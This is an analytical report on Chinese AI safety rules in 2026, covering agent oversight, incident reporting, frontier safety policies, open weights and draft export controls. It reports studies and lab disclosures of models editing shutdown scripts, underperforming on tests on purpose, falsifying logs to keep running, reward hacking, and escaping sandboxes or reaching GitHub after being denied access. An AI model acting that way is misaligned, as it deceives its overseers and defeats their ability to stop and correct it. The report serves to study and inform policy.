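An employee's power to stop an agent depends on the workplace. A clerk who has to find a manager before pausing the agent, or who gets blamed for every late payment, has little real power to use the stop button. The May opinions give the final say to the "user", but in a company the user may be a junior employee, and someone else may have set the agent's goals.

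All four conditions have to hold at the same time. If each holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four hold in only 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Real failures are not independent, because an employee who is short of time will also read less of the invoice. But the calculation shows why a strong result on one condition is little evidence that the whole arrangement works. The companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles, which makes sense, since a well-staffed review team can do little if the stop command fails.

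### Evidence that models can resist a stop command

Besides the models that disabled shutdown scripts or hid their abilities in tests, a box in TC260's Framework 3.0 describes one that exploited flaws in its test environment to break out and enter real outside systems to improve its score. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to operate and interrupt, and makes the results of safety evaluations harder to trust.

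The box attributes the shutdown and evaluation cases to industry reports without naming a model or study. The shutdown case closely matches *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), from the American nonprofit Palisade Research. Its researchers had models work through simple maths problems, then warned them that the computer was about to shut down. Some models altered the shutdown script so that they could finish, sometimes even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The description of hidden abilities resembles a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, in which some models did worse on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to the skill being removed. These are probably the original studies, judging only by the similarity of the descriptions.

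A model can edit a shutdown script only if someone has given it permission to change that file or it finds a way around the restriction. In the first case, as with the invoice, the remedy is to keep the stop mechanism on a system the agent has no access to. The breakout from a test environment is more worrying because the restriction itself failed.

Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, found similar behaviour when they tested ten leading models as agents in situations where only a harmful action would complete the task. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases, according to AI Safety in China's summary. Some agents that detected signs of an approaching shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating. Models with stronger reasoning misbehaved no less, but moved from deception to openly breaking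 the rules and justifying it. A Fudan University team instead found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate.

The researchers designed these situations to force a conflict, so the 65% figure does not estimate how often an agent misbehaves while paying invoices. The falsified logs are still direct evidence that an operator should not let an agent keep the only record of its own conduct.

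Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider the fear of runaway agents overstated. In their view, the feared scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can set quotas on computing power, cap an agent's credit, restrict its access and shut it down. This argument is strong for payments, because a bank can refuse any transfer above 50,000 yuan however clever the agent is. It is weaker for an agent that writes code or administers servers, because it may work on the systems that enforce the quotas.

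Some proposed remedies also depend on the agent's help. AIR, a system from Tianjin University, detects an incident, guides the agent in using its own tools to contain and fix it, and then writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage. That is a good result for honest mistakes, but an agent that falsifies logs to avoid shutdown should not be relied on to clean up its own incident. AgentDoG, from Shanghai AI Lab, partly avoids this problem by using a separate model to monitor the agent and diagnose what went wrong.

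### Binding rules, guidance and the standard still to come

The CAC and its partners issued the agent opinions on 8 May 2026. The text contains neither an effective date nor a penalty clause, and Mondaq calls it a policy document. Some accounts wrongly say the opinions became enforceable on 15 July, possibly because articles discuss them together with the companion chatbot measures, which took effect that day. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao), for instance, presents the rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI as three developments that China introduced in July 2026.

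News reports can also make the opinions sound stricter than they are. A Reuters article in The Standard (2026) describes them as rules that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. In the Chinese text, which Sinocism published next to an English translation, the corresponding sentence is part of an item on improving the tools for building agents. It does not name anyone who must do this, so an inspector could hardly hold a particular company responsible.

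Item 11 of the opinions comes closest to an enforcement plan. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. For entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. An agent that pays invoices could fall into either category, because paying bills is office work but also moves money.

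| Document | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures | Normative document, in force | Controllability as a point for review before a project goes ahead |
| May 2026 opinions | Policy opinion | User's final say, tracing, interruption and recovery |
| Framework 3.0, Appendix 2 | Non-binding | Identity, least privilege, human approval, withdrawal of credentials |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | Guiding standard | Identity codes, identity management, communication between agents, tool calls |
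| T/SIA 065-2025 | Voluntary association standard | Safety of agent behaviour |
| November 2026 pact | Voluntary pledge | Monitoring, circuit breakers, user control over important matters |
| Basic safety requirements for agent applications | Mandatory standard, in drafting | Agent products and services offered to the public |

The China Software Industry Association published the association standard, *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent*, in 2025, seven months before the government's opinions.

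Officials already have some power to act against companies that run AI agents carelessly. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that operate agents, like other network operators, to protect network security. Mondaq argues that a firm could face administrative and civil liability for failing to apply least privilege, control access, separate credentials or audit logs. These general duties apply most clearly to permissions and records. No binding rule for general-purpose agents appears to require a working stop command or human approval of risky actions.

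The planned mandatory standard could provide such a rule. In July 2026 the national standards authority approved the project, numbered 20263116-Q-252, under the title "Basic safety requirements for agent applications". Xinhua reports that the CAC is in charge of it and that China Mobile leads the drafting together with an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. China Mobile had already taken part in the study of agents that falsified logs. The stated aim is to turn broad red lines into requirements that testers can check, and to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. The problems it is meant to address include runaway permissions, misuse of tools and agents that depart from the user's intention.

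No draft text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the standard will include a shutdown test. Other standards may follow, since a TC260 report on agents from spring 2026 proposes eight new ones, six of them for the next one or two years. The report identifies 11 threats, and its countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in the system. Companies may also get extra time to comply. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that in November the planning official Wang Ruomeng promised transition periods for new AI rules.

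The standard will cover only products and services offered to the public, which leaves out a large group of agents. A consumer who pays a bill with an agent on a phone should benefit from it. If the furniture maker buys its agent from a company that sells to anyone, the standard may apply to the seller. If it builds the agent itself and uses it only in its own accounts department, the standard probably will not apply, even though that agent could also send the 48,000 yuan to the fraudster.

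## Duties on catastrophic misuse, loss of control and incident reporting

The company that deploys an agent is responsible for most of the controls on it. The developer of the underlying model faces risks before any customer uses it, because the model may already be able to escape its test environment or help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI catastrophe as an event likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor.

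### What the law requires of a leading developer

A company that has trained one of China's most capable models and wants to offer it as a public chatbot must file the service and keep it from producing illegal content, which would surely include instructions for a chemical weapon. The AI rules require little more on biological and chemical misuse. The company does not have to find out how capable the model is in these subjects, or whether an untrained person could get further with its help than with a search engine.

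TC260 came closer to such a requirement in February 2024, when it told providers in a technical document to pay close attention to long-term risks. Zhang and colleagues point out that the document named self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons. None of these is among the 31 risks in the national standard that replaced it.

A developer must secure its own networks, but no published rule requires it to measure how well its model can attack other networks. Trade law may change this indirectly. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. If the ban took effect,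 developers would have a strong reason to test their models, because they could hardly know otherwise whether it applied to them. The ban would presumably not affect models offered only inside China.

The closest thing to a duty on loss of control is the ethics committee's review of whether a project is controllable, which carries no penalty of its own. Framework 3.0 goes further in describing the danger but places no greater demands on companies. In it, TC260 calls for active study of shared norms on catastrophic risks, which suggests that developers do not yet have agreed norms to follow.

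| Subject | Binding duty | Advice, pledge or draft |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Keep illegal content out of a public service | Capability tests and red lines in a voluntary framework |
| Cyber misuse | Keep illegal content out of a public service; secure the company's own networks | Red teaming under the safety commitments; draft export ban |
| Loss of control | Ethics review that considers controllability | Framework 3.0; tests for deception and self-replication in a voluntary framework |
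| Incidents | Report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities | TC260's guide to grading incidents and preparing for them |

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion in autumn 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require leading developers to assess risks based on what a model can do.

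As of early December 2026, no published national rule requires a company to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon. None of the filing rules, the national standard or the ethics measures prescribes a test of dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding such tests to the filing procedure, which suggests that it does not already include them. Officials may still ask for them privately, and an ethics committee could demand one for a particular project.

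### The safety commitments of 2024 and 2025

Developers have promised more than the law requires. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a state-backed association. They pledged to test models and services before and after release. The testing includes red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and checks on whether the model follows its developer's intentions. The companies also made promises about safety teams, data and infrastructure security, openness about their models, and research on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

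The alliance and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, run the website for the commitments. A revised version came out in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a session hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a group of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

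Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compares the two versions. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, which originally promised to advance research on frontier safety, now also covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk scenarios. The revision removed the mention of agents and robots and did not define the frontier risks. It also added a seventh commitment, to take part in international exchanges on AI safety. Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE joined the original signatories, bringing the total to 22.

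The new sixth commitment is an improvement because it covers what companies do with their products as well as their research. But a company could argue that it had kept the commitment by studying deepfake fraud. The published summaries include no level of danger at which a signatory would have to delay a release.

Three Chinese developers had already made a stricter promise. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, MiniMax, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and 01.AI joined 17 other companies in pledging to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three had done so, and that five signatories from other countries had not either.

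### Yellow lines and red lines

The most detailed Chinese text on these risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It is a model policy for developers to adopt, and it covers seven areas:

- attacks on computer systems
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that a system carries out without human control
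- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

In each area, the developer watches for two lines. A yellow line is an early warning. When a model approaches it, the developer is supposed to strengthen safeguards and add oversight before continuing. A red line marks a risk the framework treats as unacceptable, and crossing it can lead to limits on the model's further development or release.

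Before a model exists, the developer predicts what it will be able to do using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the amount of data and computing power used in training. The developer then tests the finished model before release and monitors it afterwards.

One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework suggests two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, for measuring how close a model is to crossing it. A high score is a reason for concern, but someone still has to decide what score counts as crossing the line. Question sets also cannot measure whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory. Researchers test that with "uplift" studies, which compare people who use the model with people who have only other tools.

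Although the framework does not bind any developer, Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied it to 18 leading models and published the results in a technical report.

### Who checks, and what companies have published

No public body appears to audit whether the signatories keep their promises. In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies carry out the commitments, and by July the website summarised 43 common practices. Concordia AI considered these summaries too generic to show what individual companies do. CnAISDA is not set up to test leading models independently, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea the American developer Anthropic supports.

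CAICT tests models, but its assessments are voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026. It then invited companies to register for a round of assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026)). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that another state-led benchmark, in preparation in July, covers more ordinary problems such as data leaks and false answers.

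Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* says the platform is needed because developers' self-assessments lack common standards and independent verification. Such outside testing can reveal a dangerous model but not whether the developer ran the tests it promised.

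Companies publish little that would let outsiders check compliance. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted only specific results for a named model, on subjects such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous abilities, and found them for 31 releases (3.6%). Only nine of those releases had results available by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

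The nine launch-day documents also gave little coverage to the most serious risks. SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that only four of them dealt with how the model behaves and only three covered cyberattack or biological capabilities. When developers published results after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349.

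The companies may have tested their models without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly did when it evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities. The percentage may also be low partly because the 857 releases probably include many small models and minor variants. But 93% of the reasoning models, which are usually among a developer's more capable products, had no published results either. In a separate Concordia AI survey, cited by Zhang and colleagues, three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations.

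SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its count is not enough to tell how much worse the Chinese record is. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. None of the companies it graded, including the American ones, scored above a C. The institute's next report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

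Some developers have done more than the rules require. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the time to evaluate the model with vetted security partners and published its scores on two hacking benchmarks. Tencent and Moonshot later reduced the hacking abilities of new models before releasing them. Ding and Anderson connect these steps with the proposed export ban, but Z.ai acted two months before the ministry published its draft. The company may have anticipated the rule, or worried about its reputation or the danger itself.

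### Reporting an incident to the authorities

Chinese rules are stricter about what a company must do after an incident. On 22 September 2025 TC260 issued a practice guide on emergencies in generative AI services. A provider that follows it first assigns the incident to one of ten categories, such as harmful content, a data leak or a cyberattack (MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025)). It then grades the incident by the importance of the affected service and data, the loss to the business and the harm to society.

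The guide sorts incidents into four levels: "especially major" (Level 1), "major" (Level 2), significant (Level 3) and general (Level 4). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2. The guide tells companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. It mentions an AI service that shares hacking techniques, but not help with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control. A provider would have to fit either of those events into a category written for something else.

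The guide is only advice, so the duty to report comes from the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Measures use the same four levels as the guide and require a report for any incident at Level 3 or above. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, must report within one hour. Most other companies must inform the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the company must submit a full account of its causes, the damage and the lessons learned.

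Suppose an agent in training at the Hangzhou company breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its appointment system. If the damage reaches Level 3, the company and the hospital both have to report it within hours. But if engineers stop the agent just before it breaks in, there may be no damage to grade and so nothing to report. The company probably wouldn't have to report a model that hides an ability from its testers either. Near misses like these would be the most useful warnings of a loss of control, but the measures seem to let the company decide whether to report them.

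Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute counted binding incident reporting as a strength and thought it gave Chinese companies better basic accountability than Western ones in some respects. The reporting deadlines are short, but the reports go only to officials.

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that the national measures do not require companies to tell the public about incidents. The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to notify people whose data has leaked, with some exceptions, but this would not cover an agent that attacked a network without exposing anyone's data. The United States has no comprehensive federal duty of public disclosure either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the public first heard about it from the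 victim. Colville argues that disclosure by victims would be less reliable in China, where they also report serious incidents to the authorities.

Employees could also provide information, but many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy. One group of legal experts added whistleblower protection to its proposal for an AI law in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.

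Officials sometimes warn the public themselves. In March 2026 China's national computer emergency response centre said that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. Regulators also restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. They acted quickly, but OpenClaw was already in wide use, so people could see its faults. The public would learn of an incident inside a laboratory only if the company or the government disclosed it.

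### What laboratories disclose about their agents

Developers' technical papers on their models are one of the few public sources on such incidents. Colville reviewed the Chinese papers of 2026 and found that they all describe reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way its developers did not intend. For example, an agent given a programming task might search the internet for the answer. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that reward hacking is an inevitable result of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal.

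| Developer | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by other channels after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during early training |
| Xiaomi and Z.ai | Agents used the network access they had to look for answers outside the test environment |
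| Alibaba | In a comparison of several companies' models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its sandbox, and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried |
| MiniMax | Models gamed their rewards in mathematical proofs and chatbot training; nothing about attempts to leave a sandbox |

None of the papers reports that an agent broke out of a properly secured sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems) or damaged an outside party's systems, and Colville knew of no outside evaluator with evidence of this. However, Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. The two accounts are compatible only if that environment had a weakness in its set-up.

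The differences in the table may reflect candour more than behaviour. DeepSeek has the worst list of incidents, but it also disclosed the most detail. If regulators or journalists treated its paper as proof that its models were the most dangerous, other companies would have a reason to publish less.

Companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures, as Z.ai did with a list of security flaws found by GLM-5.3. The company had published the list on its website and said that it contained only flaws that were already public. It later removed the list, and now says on the website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as evidence that disclosure depends on the government's consent, since Chinese rules also control how companies may publish such flaws. The need to protect users by keeping unrepaired flaws secret would not explain the removal of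 flaws that were already public. Z.ai may have acted on an official's instruction or out of caution.

### A proposal to make safety policies mandatory

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, want to make the voluntary promises a condition of filing. Their proposal centres on the frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if its model reaches a particular level of ability. The Hangzhou company might write that if its model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous biological task, the company will restrict access and protect the weights against theft. It would then test for that ability at set intervals. Deciding beforehand means the company does not have to argue about safeguards just when it wants to launch. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can also agree on what to do if it does.

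The proposal would add two requirements to the filing procedure. Providers already submit documents on their training data and monitoring, and would also have to submit a safety policy with several thresholds above the current model's abilities. They already test for 31 risks, and would also have to test for catastrophic ones, perhaps using tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. The rules could let each developer choose its own thresholds or set the same ones for all developers. TC260 could write the details into a new standard, or lawmakers could include the requirements in a future AI law.

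Zhang and colleagues organize their proposals around the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law, which TC260's guide also uses. The safety policy belongs mainly to the first two phases, and they suggest further measures for the other two.

| Phase | TC260's guide | Possible additions |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Response plans, teams, training and drills | Thresholds with a planned safeguard for each; exchange of information on threats between developers |
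| Monitoring and early warning | Real-time monitoring of inputs, outputs and traffic | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; computing providers watch for models that copy themselves |
| Response and rescue | Grading the incident, suspending or retraining the service, notifying regulators | Limits on access inside the company as well as for the public |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Audits and updated plans | Investigations that do not assign blame; exercises based on past incidents |

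The European Union and California already have rules of this kind. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but if developers of the most powerful models don't sign it, they must show in another way that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk for mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and report the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, and face penalties of up to $1 million. Both sets of rules are based on what a model can do, unlike China's filing duty.

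There are several objections to the Chinese proposal. Zhang and colleagues concede that safety policies work best for dangers that someone has foreseen and can measure, and that the policies depend on good tests and sensible thresholds. A model that deliberately performs badly in tests could appear to be below a threshold it had crossed.

Companies can also weaken their own policies. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It argued that one company could not solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policies should be binding, since a law would also apply to competitors. Their argument is convincing only if the law also fixes the thresholds or controls how companies revise them. Otherwise a developer close to its own threshold could rewrite its policy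 and still comply with the law. Thresholds set by officials would be harder to evade but could quickly become outdated.

Using the filing system would make the proposal quicker to introduce, but would also carry over the system's limits. The CAC would need experts who could judge a biological test. It would also have to define a frontier developer, because requiring safety policies from every filed service would produce mostly paperwork. Filing does not cover models that a laboratory uses only internally. To cover them, the duty would have to start during training, and that change probably requires a new regulation or statute.

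The planned safeguards also assume that the developer can still restrict the model when a test reveals a danger. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do this within minutes, but one that has published the weights cannot take them back.

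## Open-weight models and the limits of rules for service providers

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone download, run and alter the model. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have released models this way. Most Chinese AI rules are written for companies that keep their models on their own servers and offer them as a service, and the Interim Measures contain no article on releasing weights.

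### From the laboratory to someone else's version

Suppose a laboratory in Hefei trains a model, launches a chatbot based on it and later uploads the weights under a licence that permits changes. A start-up in Shenzhen downloads the weights, trains the model further to answer questions it used to refuse, and publishes the altered version. A company in São Paulo then uses that version to build a product for Brazilian users.

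| Step | Who acts | Main duties under Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Laboratory | Ethics review for some projects; security of its own networks |
| Public chatbot in China | Laboratory | Filing, content control, labels |
| Release of the weights | Laboratory | None specific to weights in the Interim Measures; export registration if the model is on the draft list of October 2026 |
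| Altered version as a public service in China | Start-up | Its own filing, content control and labels |
| Altered version for its own staff only | Start-up | General security and data law; exempt from the Interim Measures |
| Altered version offered only in Brazil | Brazilian company | None under the Interim Measures |
| Private use on a home computer | User | No provider's duties; criminal law still applies |

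Releasing the weights is the hardest step to classify under the rules. Article 2 covers services that generate content, and weights generate nothing until someone runs them. The CAC could argue that uploading a model for anyone to download counts as offering it to the public, but none of the published enforcement cases described earlier involved a release of weights.

A start-up that alters a laboratory's open-weight model takes on a full set of duties once it opens a chatbot in China. It probably can't use the quick registration route, because it has changed the weights. The laboratory has no duty under the Measures to approve or monitor the altered version. If a Brazilian company using the model began serving users in China, the CAC could have the service blocked, but it couldn't block copies running in Brazil.

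Download sites inside China may be partly responsible for the models they host. In the Ultraman case, the court held a platform liable for assisting infringement after users shared an image model on it. A site that knowingly hosted a model built for fraud might face a similar claim, although that judgment was about copyright.

### Safeguards that others can remove

TC260 notes in Framework 3.0's catalogue of risks that others can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that its developer cannot repair every copy.

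Further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse requests because that tendency is stored in the same parameters as its other behaviour. The download also does not include the filters around a hosted model. In Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters active, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

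Repair fails for open-weight models for a different reason. When a developer fixes a hosted model, every user gets the new version with their next request. Someone who has downloaded the weights has to choose to replace them, and a person who wants the flaw will keep the old version.

TC260 also criticises closed models because their developers alone design the safety mechanisms, which outsiders find hard to check and users cannot adjust. The Framework therefore calls for clear responsibilities for developers, service providers and users rather than for closing models. It has separate guidelines for developing models, building applications, operating applications and using them. In the example, the laboratory would follow the first set, the start-up the first three and its customers the last. But the guidelines are voluntary, so a start-up that removed the refusals on purpose might not follow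 them.

For now, developers largely decide for themselves whether to release a model's weights. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy requires separate internal approvals for a hosted service and an open-weight release. To decide on a release, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest model that anyone can already download and with leading closed models. DeepSeek presumably reasons that a model no more capable than existing downloads adds little danger.

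That comparison can miss a large cumulative increase, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each beat the previous one by 5% on some measure of hacking skill, the last is 63% above the starting point.

### The draft export controls

The closest thing to a Chinese rule on model weights is a proposed change to export controls. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control catalogue. Exporters could not send prohibited technologies abroad and would need a licence for restricted ones. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six prohibited and 17 restricted AI items. The table groups the main ones, following Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

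| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal class | Those trained on "important data", the class below; core technology of models that meet a threshold |
| Cyber | AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
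| Agents | High-performance agents used in those same sensitive settings | Advanced planning, tool use and cooperation between agents |
| Synthetic media | Systems for verifying content in cross-border data | Detectors with at least 98% accuracy and recall |
| Hardware and language | None | Chip design, clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, voice recognition, translation |

For large models, "core technology" includes the weights, source code and architecture. A licence would be necessary if the model met any one of three conditions:

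- at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares these conditions with existing models, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the compute threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

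The two thresholds give such different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. The name of the last Qwen model indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. To reach the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it would need about 175 trillion tokens (10²⁶ / (6 × 95 × 10⁹)). A model of the same size that used all its parameters for each token would need about 7 trillion.

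The ranking condition is much vaguer. The draft names no ranking body, and the measures it lists include how often people use a model, how efficiently it was trained and how safe it is. Read literally, the condition could bring a model under the controls for being one of the ten safest in the world.

The ministry proposes easier treatment for open-weight releases. Open-sourcing restricted AI technology would get "automatic licensing", and the ministry says exports could go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences for technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days.

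The draft also exempts technology that is already public. The Hefei laboratory would need a licence because of its model's size and would probably get one automatically. The Brazilian company could then use the published weights freely. It is less clear whether the start-up's changes would count as new technology and need their own licence.

Whether export controls apply to a restricted model depends on how a company provides it abroad. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the controls would not apply to a foreign customer's use of the model through a programming interface, because the customer gets only its answers. Handing over the weights would require a licence, even if the Chinese company kept the intellectual property. A company that ran the model in its own cloud abroad would also be exporting it, but could qualify for an automatic licence.

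### Would they work as a safety control?

The revised catalogue was not in force in early December 2026. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes it as a proposal. Companies do, however, have a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies. This duty began on 16 October and also covers exports already under way on that date. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

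Registration does not seem to have delayed releases. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing (etnet, *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用*, 2026). DeepSeek may have registered DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, which it published on 20 October.

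If the draft took effect unchanged, the ban on malicious-code technology would be its strongest safety measure. Automatic licences are only for restricted items, so a developer could not use one to publish a prohibited technology. According to Colville's summary, the criteria include success at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes and self-replication, which the filing tests leave out. But the ban also depends on whether the technology can attack sensitive systems, and officials would have to decide whether it covers a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking.

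The proposal may already have influenced one model release. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, so users could not download the full version. They present this as part of the response to the draft, though Alibaba may also have wanted to protect its revenue.

The rest of the draft does less for safety. None of the AI items in Akin's summary concerns help with biological or chemical weapons, although the biomedical part would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. The licence for large models depends on size or rank and does not require a safety test. Because public technology is exempt, the controls stop applying to a dangerous model once someone releases it. According to ChinaTalk, this gives developers an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

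The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the draft makes more sense as a means of control and leverage, because chip designs and large computing clusters carry no obvious risk of misuse. The registration duty also covers foreign takeovers, such as Meta's attempt to buy the agent start-up Manus, which Chinese authorities reversed. The article adds that access through a programming interface remains unrestricted because it keeps foreign users dependent on a Chinese provider.

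Its general argument is persuasive, but the last point fits a safety motive equally well. A provider can monitor an interface and cut off an abuser, but it can do neither once it hands over the weights. The officials' motives may also matter less than how they use the licences. Colville thinks they mainly want to monitor exports but could later use the licences to delay or block a release. That would give China a way to hold back a dangerous open model, provided someone had tested it and told the ministry in time.

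### The Chinese debate on openness

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, support economic innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. The last argument is strong, since Naseh and colleagues could trace censorship to R1's weights only because DeepSeek had published them.

Open weights can also help defenders. A hospital can run an open model on its own network to look for security flaws without sending its code to another company. Z.ai warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3. The warning helps only those that install the patches before attackers find the same flaws.

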